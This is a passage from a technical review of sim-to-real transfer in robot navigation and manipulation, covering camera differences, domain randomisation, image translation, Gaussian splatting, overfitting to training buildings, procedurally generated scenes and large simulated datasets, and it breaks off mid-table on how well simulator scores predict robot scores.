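| Record of a simulated success | 3 | 371 s | 364–381 s |

All six trials with simulated material were faster than any trial without it. In three more trials, the model received a record of a real success instead and took 293 seconds on average, though two of these trials began from new positions. Even the fastest trials took several minutes to reach the button, because the model had to stop to reason between movements.

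The model mostly carried over geometry from the simulation. It used the files to calculate where the arm would be for given joint angles, or copied an arm position from the simulated attempt and then adjusted it to what the cameras saw. In two trials it also copied a move to the left that suited the simulated lobby and had to correct it in the real one. The test was very small, with three trials per condition, one robot and one task. It also depended little on the simulator's contact physics. The real button was stiff and its light unreliable, so He and colleagues counted a trial as a success when an operator confirmed that the gripper's tip had touched the button, whether or not the button went in.

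## Synthetic images and real cameras

A policy with accurate motor models and a correct collision rule can still fail on a robot because it misinterprets the camera's images. Most of the agents described so far learned from simulated images, which differ from those a robot's camera captures. Some differences are obvious, such as a sofa that merges into the wall behind it. Others are hard for a person to notice but can still make a neural network choose the wrong action.

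### What a simulated camera gets wrong

A scanned building is a surface of small triangles with photographs stretched over it. Where the scanner had a poor view, the surface has a hole or the nearest colours smear across the gap, so chair legs disappear and plants turn into blobs. Shadows and reflections stay where they were on the day of the scan because they are part of the photographs. Rooms assembled from digital models don't have these holes, but their surfaces are usually plainer than real ones.

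Simulated depth images are usually more accurate than real ones. The simulator gives the exact distance to every surface, whereas a depth camera estimates it and makes errors on mirrors, screens and distant objects.

A robot's camera also has its own lens, height above the floor and limit on the contrast it can record. In the Coda office, replacing the scanner's photographs with the robot's lowered performance by 6.4 points. In VLN-PE, a low camera and dim light each reduced one agent's performance by more than 10 points.

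The effect of the lens is easy to calculate. An object of width w at distance d, seen through a lens that covers an angle θ from side to side, fills this share of the picture's width:

share = w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2))

The simulated camera in a standard object-goal benchmark covers 79 degrees, while the camera on Stretch, a light wheeled robot with an arm, covers 42 degrees. A sofa 1 m wide and 3 m away fills 20% of the wide picture and 43% of the narrow one. To fill 43% of the wide picture, it would have to be 1.4 m away. A policy that learned to judge distance by apparent size would therefore stop the robot much too early.

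Training does not discourage a network from using such details, because they are reliable in the simulator. In the simulation study that Truong and colleagues ran during the pandemic, a point-goal agent trained on clean images had an SPL of 0.84 in the replica laboratory. Adding mild random noise to its colour and depth images cut this to 0.04, while realistic movement errors alone cut it only to 0.57. Agents trained with noise also failed on clean images.

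### Three ways to find an object in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative robot test of this problem. The team sent a Stretch robot into six homes it had never seen to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of such an object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The team compared three methods over the same 60 runs, which took about 45 hours of robot time in total.

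- The classical method labels the objects in each image with a detector trained on real photographs, then uses depth to place them on a map seen from above, with cells 5 cm wide. The robot drives to the nearest unexplored area until the target appears on the map.
- The modular method uses the same detector, map and route planner, but a network trained in simulation looks at the map and chooses where to explore. It can learn, for example, which rooms are likely to contain a toilet.
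- The end-to-end method is a single network that turns colour, depth and object labels directly into steps and turns. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in Habitat, and some versions then had 150 million steps of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Simulated benchmark | Six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The 77% and the 23% come from different versions of the end-to-end agent. To choose one for the six homes, Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and compared them in a single home, which they also scanned to make a replica. They ran each version ten times on the robot.

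| Version | Camera in training | Detector trained on | Training method | Benchmark | Replica | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation only | 48% | 50% | 30% |

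The team tested version 4 in all six homes. Its score fell from 48% to 23%, a drop of 25 points rather than the 54 points between the headline figures. Version 1, which scored 77%, never succeeded on the robot, so its drop was larger than 54 points.

The versions that did best in simulation did worst in the real home. The four had only zero, zero, one and three successes there, so their order is weak evidence that reinforcement learning or the simulated detector hurt real-world performance. But the drop from eight successes in the replica to none in the real home is much too large to be due to chance.

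On the robot, the end-to-end agent often saw its target but failed to stop near it, or kept returning to places it had already searched. In 18 of its 46 failures, it also hit things more than 20 times.

### Why the modular design was spared

Gervet and colleagues tested object detectors separately, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the detected objects matched the true ones. A detector trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on images from the real home and 0.35 on simulated ones. A detector trained on simulated images scored 0.45 in simulation and 0.10 in the real home. The modular method used the detector trained on real photographs, so the robot's camera images were the type its detector had been trained on.

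The only part of the modular method that trained in simulation took a grid map as input, not images. The map marks the locations of things like couches and obstacles, and a map of a real living room looks much like a map of a simulated one. Changing the camera also makes little difference, because the software corrects for the lens when it places objects on the map.

Version 3 of the end-to-end agent used a detector trained on real photographs but still succeeded in only one of ten runs, probably because its network also received the raw colour and depth images.

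The 90% result may overstate the benefit of simulated training. The classical method, which had no navigation network trained in simulation, reached 80%, and a difference of six runs in 60 could be chance. The modular design transferred well largely because little of it came from the simulator.

The modular agent did better in real homes than in simulation, partly because the simulator's scans were harder to interpret. Detector errors on distorted objects caused failures in 10.1% of simulated episodes, and faults in the map of walkable floor caused another 5.5%. Of the six failures in real homes, none came from the detector and five came from the depth camera, for example when noise made a doorway look blocked on the map or a mirror made it look as if there were a second bed.

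The simulated score also depended on how the team counted successes. The simulator recorded success in 67% of the modular agent's 1,093 episodes. The team raised this to 81% by also counting 157 episodes in which the agent had gone to an unlabelled object of the right kind.

### Paired apartments in RoboTHOR

Deitke, Han and colleagues (2020) set up a more systematic comparison two years earlier in *RoboTHOR*. They designed 89 simulated apartments and built physical versions of 14 of them, one at a time, in a space of 8.8 by 3.9 m. Movable walls and mostly IKEA furniture let them switch apartments in about half an hour, and the materials cost roughly $10,000.

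An agent with a colour camera learned to find a television and was then tested in apartments it had not seen. On easy, medium and hard trips, it succeeded 55%, 29% and 1% of the time in simulation, and 33%, 17% and 0% of the time on a LoCoBot robot. The robot's percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six runs at each level, too few to say much about the size of the drop.

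To rule out unfamiliar layouts as a cause, the team ran a second test with an agent trained in a simulated copy of the apartment where the robot would run. In simulation, the agent succeeded on nearly every trip, with an SPL between 0.82 and 0.86. On the robot, it succeeded on all the easy trips, 83% of the medium ones and half of the hard ones, but its SPL was only between 0.12 and 0.29. The agent had learned the apartment, but on the robot it kept wandering off the route. Differences between simulated and real images and errors in movement could both be responsible.

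To compare the images alone, Deitke and colleagues collected 846 simulated and 846 real images from the same locations. The pairs look alike to a person, but a standard image-recognition network's internal features for the real and simulated images formed separate groups. The navigation agent used the same network to process images.

They also trained an agent with a 90-degree lens and tested it with the robot's 42.5-degree one. The agent mostly turned on the spot. Its success rate on easy trips fell to 16%, and it failed all the others. That drop was probably one success instead of two, so the turning is better evidence that the lens mattered.

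### Random colours, textures and lighting

The oldest remedy is domain randomisation of images. For each simulated episode, the software picks random materials for walls and objects, random lamps or outdoor light, and often a slightly different camera position and lens. The correct actions stay the same, so the network can rely only on features that the changes leave intact, such as shape and layout. If the range of variation is wide enough, images of a real room should fall within it.

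In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) compared different amounts of visual variation in training. They trained a G1 humanoid to open doors using only colour images and the robot's sense of its own joints. On new doors, a policy trained with plain grey surfaces succeeded in 5% to 20% of trials, depending on the type of door. Random solid colours with varied lighting raised this to between 66% and 70%, and a full library of realistic materials with varied lighting raised it to between 81% and 86%. Using only a tenth of the materials lowered success by 3 to 8 percentage points, while fixing the lighting lowered it by 8 to 25.

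These figures cover 2,160 trials, so they almost certainly come from simulation. On real doors, the final policy succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for human experts who controlled the same robot through a headset. The team did not run the grey-surface policy on the robot, so the gain from randomisation on real doors is unknown.

In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) measured a gain on robots. They trained copies of a general-purpose robot policy for eight tasks, such as putting an egg in its place or opening a fridge or drawer, and ran each task ten times in a real office. Policies trained on the simulator's plain images succeeded in 10% of runs, and those trained with random textures and lighting succeeded in 20%. Neither kind ever opened the fridge or the drawer.

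A large gap can remain after heavy randomisation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that learned three assembly tasks from 80,000 simulated runs with varied lighting, backgrounds, textures and camera positions. On the robot, they succeeded in 85%, 56% and 15% of attempts. In simulation, policies given exact object positions instead of images had succeeded in 90% to 95%. The difference combines the effects of images and contact physics, which is harder to simulate when parts fit more tightly.

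### Translating images between the two worlds

Another approach keeps the simulator as it is and changes the robot's images to match. Truong and colleagues call their version bi-directional domain adaptation, because it corrects images in one direction and movement in the other. For the images, it works like this:

1. Run an existing policy in both worlds and collect images from each. The images need not show matching scenes.
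2. Train one network, G_sim, to turn real images into simulated-looking ones, and another, G_real, to do the reverse. Two further networks learn to spot translated images, which pushes the translators to improve.
3. Penalise any difference between an image x and G_real(G_sim(x)), its translation there and back. This discourages the translators from inventing or deleting objects.
4. On the robot, pass every camera image through G_sim before the policy receives it.

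The policy never changes, so a new camera requires only a new translator. With 5,000 images from the noisy replica, the translator raised SPL from 0.04 back to 0.78. Under the heaviest noise, SPL reached only 0.51. Combined with a learned correction for movement, the method matched a policy trained on about 585,000 steps in the target setting. Truong and colleagues estimate that collecting that many steps on a robot would take 836 hours, compared with seven hours for the 5,000 their method needs.

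However, the "real" world in these tests was the simulator with artificial noise added. Removing noise is much easier than correcting the shape of a badly scanned chair. On photographs from the laboratory, the translator only reduced a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images from 101 to 83.

In the one robot test, Deitke and colleagues trained a translator of the same type on three of their apartments and ran the navigation policy in a fourth. The translated images looked convincing, with flatter textures and adjusted shadows, but the robot never succeeded. They attribute the failure to small translation errors that a person would overlook but that greatly changed the network's features.

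### Depth and pretrained vision

Depth images have no colour, texture or lighting, so a policy that uses only depth avoids much of the problem. The policies that reached every goal on the Spot robot used a depth camera and no colour images. For an arm that grasps objects, *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that depth was essential on the real robot and that policies that used only colour images failed in visually difficult scenes.

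The cost is lost information. Huang and colleagues compared depth-only policies with their best colour policies in three robot set-ups:

| Training images | Green marker among three | Pick-and-place | Pick up a radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated colour | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Depth only | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Generated realistic colour | 70% | 68% | 70% |

Depth alone did slightly better than unmodified simulated colour, but it cannot show which marker is green, and 30% is about what a robot would score by picking one at random. Huang and colleagues estimated depth from colour images with a neural network instead of using a depth camera, so a good sensor might have done better.

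Depth sensors also have errors, and simulating those errors badly can make a robot perform worse. When Gervet and colleagues trained an end-to-end agent with Habitat's model of depth noise, it did worse on the robot, which suggests that the model did not match their camera. A simpler precaution is to discard unreliable readings, as *NavDP* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did by limiting depth to between 0.1 and 3 m, both in training and on the robot.

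Cai and colleagues also gave their navigation policy a colour network pretrained on large image collections, which contain far more kinds of surface and lighting than any simulator. They credit it with faster learning but did not run the policy without it, so how much it contributed to the result is unclear. FetchMan's success on the robot depended on the choice of vision network. RoboTHOR's agent used a pretrained network too, kept frozen during training, but still failed on the robot. The type of network and its training data both matter. Size can also be a problem. *NavGSim* (2026) describes a navigation model that had to run on a remote server because of limited computing power.

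### Scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting makes the simulated images themselves more realistic. *Mobi-π* (2025) gives a typical procedure. A robot drives around a room for less than five minutes and takes 1,000 colour and depth images. Software turns the depth readings into a cloud of points and replaces the points with soft blobs, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. It then repeatedly renders the scene from the known camera positions, compares the result with the photographs and adjusts the blobs, 30,000 times in all. To draw a new view, it projects the blobs onto the picture and blends them from front to back:

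pixel colour = Σ c(i) × α(i) × (1 − α(1)) × … × (1 − α(i−1))

Here c(i) is the colour of the i-th blob along the line of sight and α(i) is how opaque it is at that pixel. Because a blob's colour depends on viewing angle, a shiny floor can look different as the robot moves, which an ordinary scan cannot reproduce.

A cloud of blobs has no solid surfaces, so a simulated robot could drive through a table. *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* (2025) therefore adds a separate layer for physics and object labels, and provides 1,000 furnished indoor scenes built this way.

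Cai and colleagues used a real robot to test the effect of training in such a scene. Their policy had learned from 56,000 routes through 1,244 ordinary simulated buildings, with random textures, random light and camera heights from 0.25 to 1.25 m. They then rebuilt a real laboratory by splatting and generated about 4,000 more routes inside it. Adding a small share of these routes to the training data raised success from 50% to 80% in the real laboratory and from 45% to 65% in the rebuilt one. A larger share lowered the results slightly. The team had produced the larger shares by repeating the same 4,000 routes, which made the training set less varied.

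They tested each type of robot in 20 runs. If each percentage comes from 20 runs, successes rose from 10 to 16, which could be partly luck. Yu and colleagues' RealNav also improved, from 25% to 85% on a robot, after training in splatted copies of its buildings, and it was tested in ten times as many runs.

Both gains come from training in a copy of the place where the robot would work, so they are not evidence that splatted images are better than ordinary ones. Cai and colleagues did not train another policy in a conventional scan of the same rooms, which would be needed to separate the effect of splatting from the effect of training in a copy. Splatting can also cause problems, as when NaVid succeeded in only 5.8% of episodes in VLN-PE's splatted laboratory.

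### Do sharper images help by themselves?

*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) argues that visual fidelity is critical to transfer and that policies trained on high-quality images can run on real robots without further training. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) puts variety first. It holds that varied, easily generated simulation data can teach a robot to cope with new viewpoints, lighting and clutter even if the physics is rough.

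Huang and colleagues' experiments are relevant to both positions. Their system, RoboRender, starts with a robot's movements in a simulator. It gives a video generator the depth images, a picture of the robot arm and a written description of a scene. The generator produces a realistic video of the same movements with new materials, lighting and backgrounds, and can add objects to the table that weren't in the simulation. The simulator's record of the correct actions still applies, so the video can be used for training.

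| Training images | Pick-and-place, cluttered table | Pick-and-place, clear table | Opening fridge or drawer | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated | 20% | 48% | 0% | 10% |
| Random textures and lighting | 33% | 70% | 0% | 20% |
| Generated video | 68% | 80% | 80% | 71% |

On a clear table, generated video beat random textures by only 10 percentage points, or about four runs in 40. The advantage was large when the team scattered other objects on the table. Of the three training sets, only the generated videos included such clutter, so most of that advantage probably comes from what the images showed rather than how real they looked.

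Opening tasks provide better evidence that realism matters. A handle often has the same colour and texture as the door around it, so the robot has to pick out fine detail. Huang and colleagues made the same number of videos from the same simulated movements with two other generators, whose output scored worse on standard measures of quality. Policies trained on the worst videos never opened the drawer or the fridge. Those trained on the middle set opened the drawer in 30% of runs but never the fridge, while those trained on RoboRender's videos opened the drawer in 90% of runs and the fridge in 70%. The other generators also made the scene look different from one camera to the next, which could confuse a policy with two cameras, so the videos differed in more than sharpness.

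The team then kept RoboRender's generator and varied only the amount of video. Policies trained on half of the simulated movements, with one video for each, failed every run of the opening task. One and a half videos per movement gave 45% success, and two gave 65%. The images were equally realistic in all three cases. With the same increase in video, pick-and-place success rose only from 48% to 58% and then levelled off.

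Realistic images therefore did not produce transfer without enough variety. Varying colour and light in crude images also failed on the opening tasks, although door handles are an unusually demanding test of vision.

*ReShoot* (2026) makes a similar point with real recordings instead of simulated ones. The researchers re-rendered demonstrations of a robot arm handling black objects, changing the objects' colours. Adding these images to the training data left the policy's performance on black objects about the same. It also let the policy handle red, blue, green and white objects on the real robot, though no one had recorded demonstrations with them.

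## Too few buildings, objects and robot bodies

A policy trained in a few buildings, with a few objects and one body, can overfit, meaning that it scores well by learning facts that hold only there, such as that the stairs come just after the green sofa. The simulation optimisation bias that Muratore and colleagues described for physical settings applies to buildings too, so scores in the training buildings tend to become less inflated as the number of buildings grows. Room-to-Room uses 61 buildings to train agents and 11 others for its main test in unseen buildings.

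### What agents memorise about a building

Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, compared the Room-to-Room scores of ten published agents. Nine did 10 to 31 percentage points better on new routes in their training buildings than in unseen buildings. The Speaker-Follower agent dropped the most, from 66.4% to 35.5%. EnvDrop, which Anderson and colleagues ran in the Coda office, fell from 62.1% to 52.2%. The tenth agent had no drop, but it succeeded only 31% of the time in either kind of building.

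The team then looked for the cause with its own agent, which succeeded 56.1% of the time in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones. Differences in how people worded the instructions for the two sets of buildings did not seem to explain the gap. The test instructions for both sets overlapped about equally with the training instructions, and at any given level of overlap the agent still did better in seen buildings.

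To test the navigation graph, researchers replaced all the image data with zeros, which left the agent only the instruction and the layout of viewpoints. It then succeeded 38.5% of the time in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, so its success rate no longer dropped in unseen buildings. Using the images had added 17.6 points in seen buildings but only 6.5 in unseen ones.

Next, the team divided each training building in two, either by area or by floor, and trained the agent on one part only.

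| Test routes | Buildings divided by area | Buildings divided by floor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping the training routes | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| Elsewhere in the same buildings | 52.6% | 47.8% |
| In unseen buildings | 46.7% | 42.4% |

The agent's performance fell by 14.7 points when it moved to a floor it had not trained on in a familiar house, and by another 5.4 points when it moved to a new house. It had therefore learned a good deal about particular rooms and something about each house as a whole.

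In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how the agent's software described each image. The usual description is 2,048 numbers from the inner layers of an image-recognition network, and these numbers encode details of colour and texture. The new descriptions were closer to a list of what is in view.

| Description of each image | Numbers per image | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's inner features | 2,048 | 56.1% | 47.5% |
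| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 1,000 | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Area covered by each detected object | 152 | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Area of each type of surface or object, from the dataset's own labels | 42 | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| The same areas, predicted by a small network | 42 | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Three of the four replacements cut the gap between seen and unseen buildings to about one point, but the object labels did so mostly by making the agent worse in seen buildings. The dataset's labels kept the score in seen buildings and raised it by 8.7 points in unseen ones, although a robot in a new house has no such labels. The predicted areas, which a robot could compute, raised the score in unseen buildings by 5.8 points.

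The 152-number description left a larger gap than the 1,000-number one, even though a shorter description leaves less to memorise. This supports the view that appearance, rather than the length of the description, is the main cause, though probably not the only one. When the team gave the predicted areas to two other published agents, the gap fell from 25.9 to 14.4 points for one and from 21.1 to 7.9 for the other.

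All these agents date from 2018 to 2020. Agents built on large vision-language models may memorise less because those models are pretrained on far more varied images. However, recent papers mostly report scores only for unseen environments.

### Houses built by rule

The direct remedy is to train in more buildings. Scanning them is slow, and Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, generated them by software instead. ProcTHOR extends AI2-THOR, the simulator of household rooms, and builds a house roughly as follows:

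1. It takes one of 16 room lists, such as a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room.
2. It cuts pieces from a simple shape to get the outline of the house and divides the inside into rooms.
3. It adds doors by rules about which rooms connect, and sets the lighting.
4. It places furniture on the floor and leaves space to move about. Objects that belong together, such as a table and four chairs, arrive as a group.
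5. It hangs windows and paintings on the walls, puts small objects on the furniture, and picks colours and textures.

The ProcTHOR team generated 10,000 houses of one to ten rooms in an hour, on a workstation with four graphics processors. HM3D, then the largest comparable set of scans, had 1,000 buildings. The 10,000 houses all draw on the same 1,633 object models, which limits their variety.

To measure the effect of scale, Deitke and colleagues trained the same object-goal agent separately on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses. They stopped each run when the agent succeeded in 80% of training episodes. They then tested all four agents, without further training, in four other sets of simulated scenes.

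| Training houses | AI2-THOR rooms | RoboTHOR apartments | Ten houses by 3D artists | HM3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 64.9% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

In the first two test sets, success rose by about 10 to 13 points each time the number of training houses grew tenfold. In the scans of real buildings, agents trained on 10,000 houses did no better than agents trained on 100. The first three test sets run in the same simulator as ProcTHOR and are also made of digital models, whereas the scans differ from it in images, layouts and objects. More houses from one generator therefore prepared the agent well for similar scenes but much less well for real buildings.

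The generated houses were more useful as a first stage of training. A fuller version of the agent succeeded in 9% of HM3D episodes before training on the scans and 53% afterward, level with the leading entries in that year's Habitat competition. In RoboTHOR's simulated apartments, the agent scored 55.0% without having trained in any of them, beating the previous best of 47.0%, and reached 65.2% after further training there. ProcTHOR's six benchmarks are all simulated, so these gains do not show how well the agent would perform on a robot.

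### The robot's body

A training set can contain thousands of buildings but only one robot body. Wasserman, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Exploitation-Guided Exploration for Semantic Embodied Navigation* with PIRLNav, an object-goal agent that learns first by imitating people and then by reinforcement. PIRLNav succeeded in 70.4% of episodes in their simulated tests on HM3D, but the released version failed all 14 runs on a wheeled robot in an apartment, an office and a food court. In one filmed run among several chairs, it never gave the stop command.

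The robot's height, size and camera differed from those in the simulator. The team changed the simulated body to match the robot and trained PIRLNav in the same buildings for another 600 million steps, twice as many as in its original reinforcement learning stage. PIRLNav then succeeded in two of 14 runs.

Two successes against none could be luck, and 14% is still far from 70%, so matching the body helped only a little at best. Gervet and colleagues similarly found that an agent retrained with their robot's camera still failed all ten of its runs. Lowering the camera may also have made the simulated images worse. Wasserman and colleagues note that the scanning cameras stood higher than their robot's, so simulated views from its height may contain more reconstruction faults.

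Their own agent, XGX, was also trained with the robot's body and succeeded in five of 14 runs. It explores with a network much like PIRLNav's. Once the target is in view and close, the robot drives to it using ordinary geometry and an object detector that does not depend on simulated training images.

Another option is to vary the robot's body during training so that the agent doesn't come to rely on one. In VLN-PE, for instance, an agent trained on images from three kinds of robot did better on each kind than agents trained on images from only one.

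### Ninety-four thousand scenes for a robot arm

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made ProcTHOR, applied this approach to robot arms at a much larger scale. The software takes a ready-made indoor scene, adds objects, and randomises the lighting, surface materials, friction, masses and camera positions. A scripted planner then picks up an object and, in some tasks, puts it somewhere. If it drops the object, it tries again. The software discards failed runs.

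The resulting dataset has 1.7 million episodes in 94,200 environments, with about 11,400 different objects to pick up. Its 5,704 hours of robot experience took about 6,500 hours of graphics-processor time to generate, so one processor produced a little under an hour of experience per hour. The team assumes that a person demonstrating on a real robot yields about 20 minutes of experience per hour, and puts the cost of its simulated data at $2 to $5 an hour.

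The team trained a policy called MolmoBot on this data alone and tested it on a real Franka arm that had to move objects into bowls, boxes and other containers. It succeeded in 95 of 120 trials. π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 47.

A second pair of policies gives the best evidence that the data made a difference. The team trained the network design of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, only on simulated data. This version succeeded in 56 trials, while the original π0, trained on real data, succeeded in 11.

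MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 depended heavily on the room, however. Each policy had 30 trials in each.

| Room | MolmoBot | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 27% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 10% |
| Office | 70% | 57% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 63% |

In the kitchen, the camera looked over the robot's shoulder, as in most of the real recordings from π0.5's last round of training. The difference there was only two trials in 30. Much of MolmoBot's overall lead may therefore come from its tolerance of unusual camera positions. That is a real advantage, but training π0.5 on recordings from more angles might reduce it.

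The number of scenes mattered less than the headline suggests. In separate pick-up tests, the team varied one factor at a time and ran 30 real trials per setting. More demonstrations improved the results. Going from 10 to 100 object classes helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the robot. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding environments made little difference in simulation or on the robot.

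ProcTHOR's agents gained much more from extra houses than MolmoBot's did, probably because an agent looking for a bed has to learn how homes are laid out, while an arm picking up a mug mostly needs to cope with what is on the table. MolmoBot's vision network was also pretrained on large image collections, and each environment has several rooms, so even the smallest set of environments may have been varied enough.

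Opening doors was harder. In simulation, a version trained only for doors succeeded 77.7% of the time. A real two-armed robot on wheels gripped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults affected five of the nine, so the trials are a poor measure of the policy's true success rate. The team also noticed that the policy had trouble with doors whose handles were on the right, which were rare in the training data.

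### New objects and new tasks

Benchmarks for robot arms can reward memorisation, as navigation benchmarks do. LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, tests policies on tasks they trained on. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports that policies scoring above 90% on LIBERO can fall below 30%, or to zero, after modest changes. Another study replaced each written instruction with a task number and nearly matched the best published scores, so a policy can score highly without understanding the instructions.

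Hickok, an independent researcher, built a benchmark for the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Of the benchmark's 138 household objects, 48 appear in training, 43 are new examples of familiar kinds, such as a different bowl, and 47 belong to kinds not seen in training. After training on 3,629 simulated demonstrations, the best policies scored about 61% in simulation, and new kinds of object were among their main weaknesses.

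A policy called Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 24 of 45 trials on a real SO-101 in an unfamiliar room, with objects from all three groups. A system in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control programs and Galaxea 0.5 did the grasping succeeded in 29. Neither had trained on real recordings from that set-up.

### Ten thousand tasks rebuilt from video

In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to collect many distinct tasks and to test on tasks left out of training. They started from videos of real robots and kept one example of each task, ignoring differences in camera angle, object colour or starting position. An AI agent then rebuilt each task in Isaac Sim. It estimated shapes and distances from the video, chose matching object models, and set properties such as mass and friction. It also wrote a program that solves the task and another that checks for success. A second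 agent compared the result with the video, checked that the solution still worked after a reset, and tried to fool the checking program.

The collection has 10,807 environments, 4,132 for a single arm and 6,675 for two arms. The team kept 500 for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that controls the robot by writing and running code. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt the training tasks and fine-tuned Qwen on about 17,000 of the resulting recordings. Qwen's success rate on the 500 test tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2%.

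Most of that gain was on single-arm tasks, where success rose from 2.0% to 40.5%. Success on two-arm tasks reached only 8.3%, largely because the model misjudged positions in space. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were not trained on the collection, succeeded on 85.8% and 76.8% of the same tasks. A shortage of such simulated tasks is evidently not the main obstacle for these models.

The test tasks were new but came from the same pipeline as the training tasks. The fine-tuned model also completed some tasks in three other simulated benchmarks where the original failed. In the only test on a real robot, the model drew a logo on a whiteboard with a Franka arm. It had not been trained to draw the logo, and it found the height of the board by making short test strokes. This shows that the model can run on a robot, but one drawing is not enough to tell how reliably.

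### Where should the variety come from?

Researchers disagree about whether variety should come from generated scenes, scenes rebuilt from real ones, or recordings of real robots. Part of the disagreement is about which kind of variety is scarce. The next table compares the two simulated collections with three sets of real recordings (DROID, Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot-World), whose figures come from *MolmoB0T*.

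| Collection | Source | Episodes | Scenes | Tasks | Robot types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Real robots | 76,000 | 564 | 86 | 1 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Real robots | 1.4 million | 311 | 527 | 22 |
| AgiBot-World | Real robots | Over 1 million | Over 100 | 217 | 1 |
| MolmoB0T | Generated scenes | 1.7 million | 94,200 | 8 | 2 |
| RoboUniverse-10K | Rebuilt from video | About 17,000 | 10,807 | 10,807 | 2 |

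The teams count tasks differently. MolmoB0T's eight tasks are broad types such as "pick", while RoboUniverse-10K counts each combination of action, objects and setting as a separate task. Even so, the generated collection has far more scenes, and the largest real one has far more kinds of robot.

The main evidence for generated scenes is MolmoBot's 120 real trials. The scenes are cheap to produce, and the software knows the correct action at every step, but a generator can only combine what its makers put in. *MolmoB0T* leaves out soft objects and tasks that depend on delicate contact because they are hard to simulate, and accepts that reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, has released its data and code, but it ran the comparison with π0.5 itself.

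Supporters of rebuilt scenes want to start from a real task and then vary it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) argues that real trials are too slow and costly to cover the range of objects, lighting and failures a robot will meet, and that a simulation should copy how a scene behaves as well as how it looks. World Labs is developing this technology and bought SceniX, a robot-simulation company, a week before publishing the piece. It reports that policies trained this way ran for hours on physical robots.

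Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, also favours simulations rebuilt from real places, but for a later stage of training. He expects robot training to follow the path of language models, with robots first imitating large datasets and then using reinforcement learning in these simulations. He thinks the second stage is needed because people cannot keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task until it becomes reliable.

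The strongest robot evidence for this side is RealNav's gain from training in copies of its own buildings, but that result may not extend to rebuilding thousands of other people's scenes. RoboUniverse-10K is the larger test of that idea, though all its measured gains are in simulation. Liu and colleagues, many of whom work at Einsia.AI, also say that a video does not show enough about hinges and latches to simulate something like a microwave door well.

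Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue for giving real robots to many independent developers. They expect paid teams to record a great deal of data in the few settings they can think of, while independent developers would each bring situations that nobody else has met. If 1% of contributors ever meet a certain situation, there is a 90% chance that none of ten contributors will meet it, but only a 5% chance that none of 300 will. More hours from the same ten people would add little. Generating more simulated scenes would also add little if the generator's designers never thought of the situation.

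The argument is plausible, but Felix and Yanase offer it as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements yet. They work at runibiLABS, which is building Origami, the low-cost robot they recommend for the purpose. They also plan to use simulation, and would run a policy on the robot only after it did well in simulation.

Other results are better evidence that real data helps. π0.5 nearly matched MolmoBot when the camera was placed as it had been in π0.5's training recordings. NaVILA failed outdoors when it was trained without videos of people touring real places. Vedder also credits GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots to its training on first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots, though he has no version of the model trained without that data to compare.

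A direct test would train the same network separately on each of the three kinds of data, at equal cost, and run all three versions on the same robot in places none of the data covers. The comparison of two π0-style policies comes closest, but it covers only generated scenes and real recordings, and the training costs were not equal.

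## How well a simulator's scores predict a robot's scores

A simulator with a large simulation-to-real gap can still help a team choose between policies if it ranks them correctly. A simulator can also come close to every real score and still rank the policies in the wrong order. This invented example has one simulator of each kind.

| Policy | Robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
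| A | 70% | 40% | 62% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 65% |
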